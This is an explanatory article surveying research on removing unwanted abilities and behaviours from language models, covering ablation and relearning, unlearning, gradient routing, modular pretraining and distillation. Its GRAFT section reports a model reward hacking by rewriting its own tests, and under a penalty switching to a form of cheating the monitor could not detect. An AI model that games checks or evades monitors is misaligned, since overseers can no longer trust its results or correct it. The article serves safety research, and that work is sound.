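An invented example shows why. Let the margin in favour of a harmful answer be $m = wf$, where $f$ is how strongly a component detects the relevant kind of request and $w$ is how strongly its output weights promote the harmful answer. A small training step that raises the margin changes $w$ in proportion to $f$ and $f$ in proportion to $w$. With a step size of $\eta$, the margin therefore rises by about

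$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(w^2 + f^2).$$

If the developer sets $w$ to zero but leaves $f$ at 1, the first step raises the margin by $\eta$. In a model that never learned the behaviour, $w$ and $f$ might both be 0.01, and the same step would raise the margin by only $0.0002\,\eta$, 5,000 times less. Real networks are far more complicated, but in them too, reconnecting a detector that still works takes less training than building a new one.

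Any model can learn a behaviour from enough data, so relearning after ablation shows little by itself. The important test is whether the ablated model learns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it.

### Removing the neurons for place names

In an early study of relearning, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tracked where in a model a removed concept reappears. They fine-tuned three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all the neurons in each model by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the models on the labelling task for eight epochs, or passes through the training data.

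The table shows the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, for all types of names.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

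DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability immediately, so its remaining neurons could not make up for the loss at run time, and the ability came back only through training. DistilGPT2 lost much less, and removing its place-name neurons did less damage than removing random ones, so the ranking had evidently missed much of what this model relied on. DistilGPT2 also ended with a higher score than it started with, probably because the original fine-tuning lasted only three epochs and more training would have improved the intact model too.

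When the concept returned, it shifted toward earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift from its last layer to the one before. Part of the shift may come from the measure, because it ranks neurons against others in the same model and the pruning had removed more neurons from the later layers.

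Neurons that took up the concept tended to have represented a similar one before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" but also to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again, combining its old role with a new one. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" for relearning, but caution that this is only a tendency.

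A developer who monitors only the ablated components during later training could therefore miss the return of a behaviour. But the study does not show that relearning was unusually fast. DistilBERT recovered within two epochs on the full training set, but it had needed only three to learn the task originally. Lo and colleagues did not compare it with a model that had never learned about place names.

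### How long unlearning lasts

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, then suppressed its knowledge of biology with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU fine-tunes a model so that its activations on unwanted text move towards a random direction. Here it changed only the MLP weights in three of the model's 16 layers.

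For comparison, the researchers also trained models from scratch on filtered data. One filter removed articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then trained every model further on a mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as the original model, which was trained on unfiltered data.

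The model treated with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, using 13 million tokens of biology text. The model with the weaker filter took 325 steps and 85 million tokens, and the model with the strict filter took 350 steps and 92 million tokens. RMU had therefore left most of what the model needed for biology in its weights, even though the treated model predicted biology text badly.

RMU retrains weights instead of deleting components, as an ablation would. But like an ablation of a few components, it leaves most of the model unchanged. The result suggests that developers who remove a behaviour by editing a small part of a finished model should not expect the removal to survive further training.

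### Ablating features while the model trains

One response is to ablate during training, so that the model learns without the ablated parts. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to fine-tuning. The developer first identifies directions or autoencoder features that represent an unwanted concept, then ablates them in every forward pass while updating the weights as usual. After training, the model can run without the ablation.

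Ordinary run-time ablation leaves the other components with the weights they learned while the unwanted features were working, whereas CAFT ablates the features during fine-tuning, so the weights adjust to their absence. The model can't reduce its training error by using the ablated features more, so it has to fit the data another way. This should help when the data fit both a harmful and a harmless lesson, because the ablation makes the harmful one harder to learn. If the data directly reward the harmful behaviour, the model may learn it through other features.

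*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports different results for ablation at run time and ablation during training. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The warnings gave almost no protection, since the model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% when the training data contained no warnings and 16.7% before fine-tuning.

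To find out why, Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder for another model, Gemma-2-2B, to look for features that were active when the model wrote insecure code. Clamping four of them to zero at run time left the rate of insecure code at 88%, but fine-tuning with them clamped reduced it to 0%. He concludes that redundant circuits compensated for the run-time ablation during the forward pass.

The experiment does not show this, because he did not measure whether any other component contributed more after the clamping. A parallel route would explain the 88% just as well. He clamped only four of the eleven features that had passed his statistical test for a real connection to the task. He did not clamp the feature he describes as the most prominent, whose activation was 150 to 180 on insecure code and less than 20 on secure code. Amplifying features by a factor of two or five also had no significant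 effect. The four features may have had little control over the behaviour, although a rate of 88% leaves little room for an increase.

The fall to 0% is also hard to interpret. Enkhbayar does not say which model he used for the clamping tests, what data he used for the second fine-tuning, or whether the features were still clamped when he tested the result. He also does not report a run with the same fine-tuning but no clamping. If the new data was secure code, training on it might have reduced the rate by itself. A separate model that he fine-tuned only on clean code wrote insecure code in 10% of its outputs.

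Enkhbayar argues that models like this must be retrained because other corrections fail. Yet one of his prompts, which told the model that its training might be compromised, also lowered the rate to 0%. He considers the prompt impractical because the developer would have to know about the problem and the model might refuse too much.

According to Enkhbayar, fine-tuning with the features clamped reduced the model's general coding ability only modestly. The more serious limitation of CAFT is that the developer has to identify the concept before fine-tuning. The method affects what a model learns from new data but does not by itself remove what it learned in pretraining.

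### Confining an ability to chosen weights

To ablate a behaviour from a finished model, researchers must find where training put it. With gradient routing, they instead choose in advance where the model will learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Gradient Routing* that pruned models relearn quickly because it is hard to identify exactly the right circuit after training.

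Training normally uses the error on each text to update all of a model's weights. Gradient routing divides the weights into a part to keep, $\theta_K$, and a part to delete later, $\theta_D$. In its simplest form, the update for a text $x$ with error $L(x)$ is

$$\theta_K \leftarrow \theta_K - \eta\, a(x)\,\nabla_{\theta_K} L(x), \qquad \theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_D} L(x),$$

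where $a(x)$ is 0 for text that teaches the unwanted ability and 1 for other text. The model still uses all its weights to predict the unwanted text, but only $\theta_D$ learns from it. After training, the developer deletes $\theta_D$.

The mask is meant to prevent backups from forming. A component in $\theta_K$ can take over an ability only if training has given it suitable weights, and the mask stops text labelled as unwanted from giving it those weights.

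Unwanted text that nobody has labelled is a bigger problem, because it updates every weight. To limit its effect, gradient routing relies on what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once $\theta_D$ has learned to predict labelled unwanted text, it also helps predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error that trains the other weights. For the correct next token, the training signal on the logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If $\theta_D$ raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the signal falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the signal reaching $\theta_K$ is about a ninth as large.

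Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They treated any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as unwanted text, which made up about 20% of the data. They added neurons to some layers, used gradient routing to direct learning from selected words in these stories to the new neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. A short round of training on the other stories then repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

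When only some of the forest stories had labels, this early version of gradient routing removed more than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When all the forest stories had labels, filtering lasted best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, once the researchers corrected for the general damage gradient routing had caused.

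Cloud and colleagues also trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and directed learning from 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. After 32 steps of training on ordinary text and a brief retraining on two virology documents, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. A typical word was then about 17% less likely than before in virology text and 3% less likely in ordinary text. The effect was similar when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, so the neurons had absorbed more than the words themselves. But the remaining effect is modest, and they did not report results for a filtered model of this size.

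### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which separates the two sets of weights more strictly. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, and treated the training text in three ways.

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
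| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The method in the middle row prepares the model for the deletion. Because the model regularly predicts text on other subjects without the reserved weights, it learns not to depend on them for those subjects. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout put similar pressure on GPT-2 small, but here the pressure should create backups only for abilities the developer wants to keep.

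The older method blocked the training signal at the activations, which still let unwanted text change some of the weights through which layers write to the residual stream. It also disturbed learning in the rest of the network. In the Wikipedia experiment, the resulting model made about as many errors as a filtered model did a fifth of the way through training. Selective gradient masking avoids both problems by blocking updates to the weights instead.

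In a test with a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge still leaked into the other weights. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved some weights for Spanish. Leakage compares two amounts of Spanish text:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data}}.$$

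When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The gradients were also some evidence of absorption, since unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did.

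The removal of biology knowledge was also durable. The model with the deleted weights needed 350 steps to regain it, the same as the model with the strict filter and seven times as many as the model treated with RMU. Part of this resistance might have come from the model being weaker overall, so the researchers compared the model with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at a similar level of general knowledge. In this comparison, it took about as long to relearn biology as the model with the weaker filter, so general weakness does not explain most of the difference from RMU. Its biology error fell faster at first, however, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

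But even before the deletion, the model predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model with 15% of the training, so the method is closer to preventing an ability than to removing one. When the researchers let biology text update more of the shared weights, the model matched an ordinary model with 70% of the training before deletion, and one with 12% after. That version would suit a developer who wants to offer the full model to trusted users, but the relearning results come from the stricter version.

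Selective gradient masking reduced performance on general subjects by the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute (the paper also gives 6%). On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the figure was 38%, compared with 7% for the weaker filter and 67% for the strict one. Shilov and colleagues tested only models with up to 254 million parameters, and they measured prediction errors, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. They also expect that users could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as they could with a filtered model.

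A developer cannot apply either form of gradient routing after a model has been trained. A model that learned biology in the usual way has no reserved weights to delete, so the developer would have to retrain it from the start.

### Separate modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled gradient routing up to models with 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds one small MLP module per restricted subject to each layer. In an 800-million-parameter model, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

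Virology text always updates the virology module, and half the time it also updates the shared weights. This deliberately lets some virology knowledge into the shared weights, which makes the complete model better at virology but separates that knowledge less cleanly. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off, depending on who is using the model.

Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. In a test on children's stories, where the modules covered different topics, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. The filtered model scored this high without seeing any stories labelled with the topic because it had learned most of what it needed from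 other stories, and even perfect deletion would leave this general knowledge in place.

To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning applied after training. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering had a larger effect on the removed subjects as the models grew, and GRAM's effect stayed close to filtering's. This is encouraging for larger models, though even the largest model tested is small by current standards. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to partly recover the removed knowledge if someone uses much more data or compute.

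GRAM mainly reduces the number of training runs. To offer five versions of a model with different restricted subjects, a developer would need five runs with data filtering but only one with GRAM, though that run must include the modules from the start of pretraining.

### Confining behaviour that a trained model is about to learn

Developers can use gradient routing on an existing model if the unwanted behaviour has not yet appeared. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. The method, GRAFT, freezes the existing weights and adds two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to every MLP layer. A monitor flags answers that contain the unwanted behaviour. Flagged answers update only one adapter, which the researchers remove after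 training, while other answers update both.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model. The model had to write code that combined given numbers to reach a target, along with a test of its own solution, and it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor recognised only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised answers that the monitor flagged instead of using GRAFT, the model stopped replacing the test, but in about 26% of its answers it removed a rule from the test, a change the monitor could not detect.

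With GRAFT, the model used the detectable form of cheating in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were active. Deleting one adapter reduced all cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training, so it kept what it had legitimately learned.

A control experiment shows that the deletion worked because of the routing. When the researchers trained both adapters on every answer and deleted the same one at the end, the model still cheated in about 22% of its answers. Both versions lost an adapter of the same size in the same layers, but without routing the cheating had also spread to the remaining adapter. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that confining a behaviour during training can make later ablation effective.

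The result also concerns an unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge of a subject such as biology. But deleting the adapter can remove only what the model learned during this training. Qwen3-8B already cheated in 4.7% of its answers before this training because the researchers had fine-tuned it on data that included cheating, and the frozen weights kept that tendency. GRAFT also needs a monitor that catches at least some of the behaviour. For the Qwen3-8B test, the researchers used a second training task with no opportunities to cheat, so that the model would learn to work with only one adapter.

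### Distillation after unlearning

To remove something a model has already learned, a developer can suppress it and then train a new model on the suppressed model's outputs. In this process, called distillation, the student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher model gives to each possible next token. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the student can copy the teacher's behaviour without inheriting the suppressed ability that remains in the teacher's weights.

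In one experiment, researchers began with models that behaved the same but had different histories. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone to serve as the teacher. They then trained two students to match the teacher's outputs on both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights.

Both students came to match the teacher almost perfectly, so a test of their outputs would have found no meaningful difference. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that had started as the bilingual model learned it much faster. The student with random starting weights took about as long as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. The same happened when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division. A model can therefore behave as if it lacks an ability and still have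 most of what it needs to regain it.

The way distillation works helps to explain this. If the teacher gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, training minimises

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The training signal for the student's logit for token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, which depends only on the outputs. If the teacher contains a dormant circuit that never affects its outputs on the training text, the student gets the same signal as from a teacher without it. Training therefore does not push a student with random starting weights to copy the circuit, or push a student that starts with the circuit to remove it as long as its outputs match the teacher's.

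In practice, no perfect teacher is available, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the result into a new model. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes about as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The protection depended on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic test, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Distillation gave less protection after RMU, which left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%.

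Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the existing one and repairing it by distillation. They called this method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It mixes the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ with random noise $N$:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much of the original weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. A higher $\alpha$ slowed relearning but required more distillation. At its strongest, UNDO made removal as durable as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, with 60 to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That saving is useful, but even 60% of a training run would be very expensive for a leading model.

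The results were weaker on a more realistic problem. Lee and colleagues used UNDO on Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge that might help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 4.88%. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off between durability and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the model too little after damaging it, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

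Distillation would be a natural step after ablating a harmful circuit, especially for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a cheaper one. But Lee and colleagues suppressed abilities by fine-tuning rather than ablating circuits, so they did not test whether distillation keeps backup components out of the student. It could keep out only backups that stay inactive on the training text. If a backup restores the harmful behaviour in the teacher outputs used for training, the student will learn that behaviour too. The developer would therefore still have to find and remove active backups before distilling.
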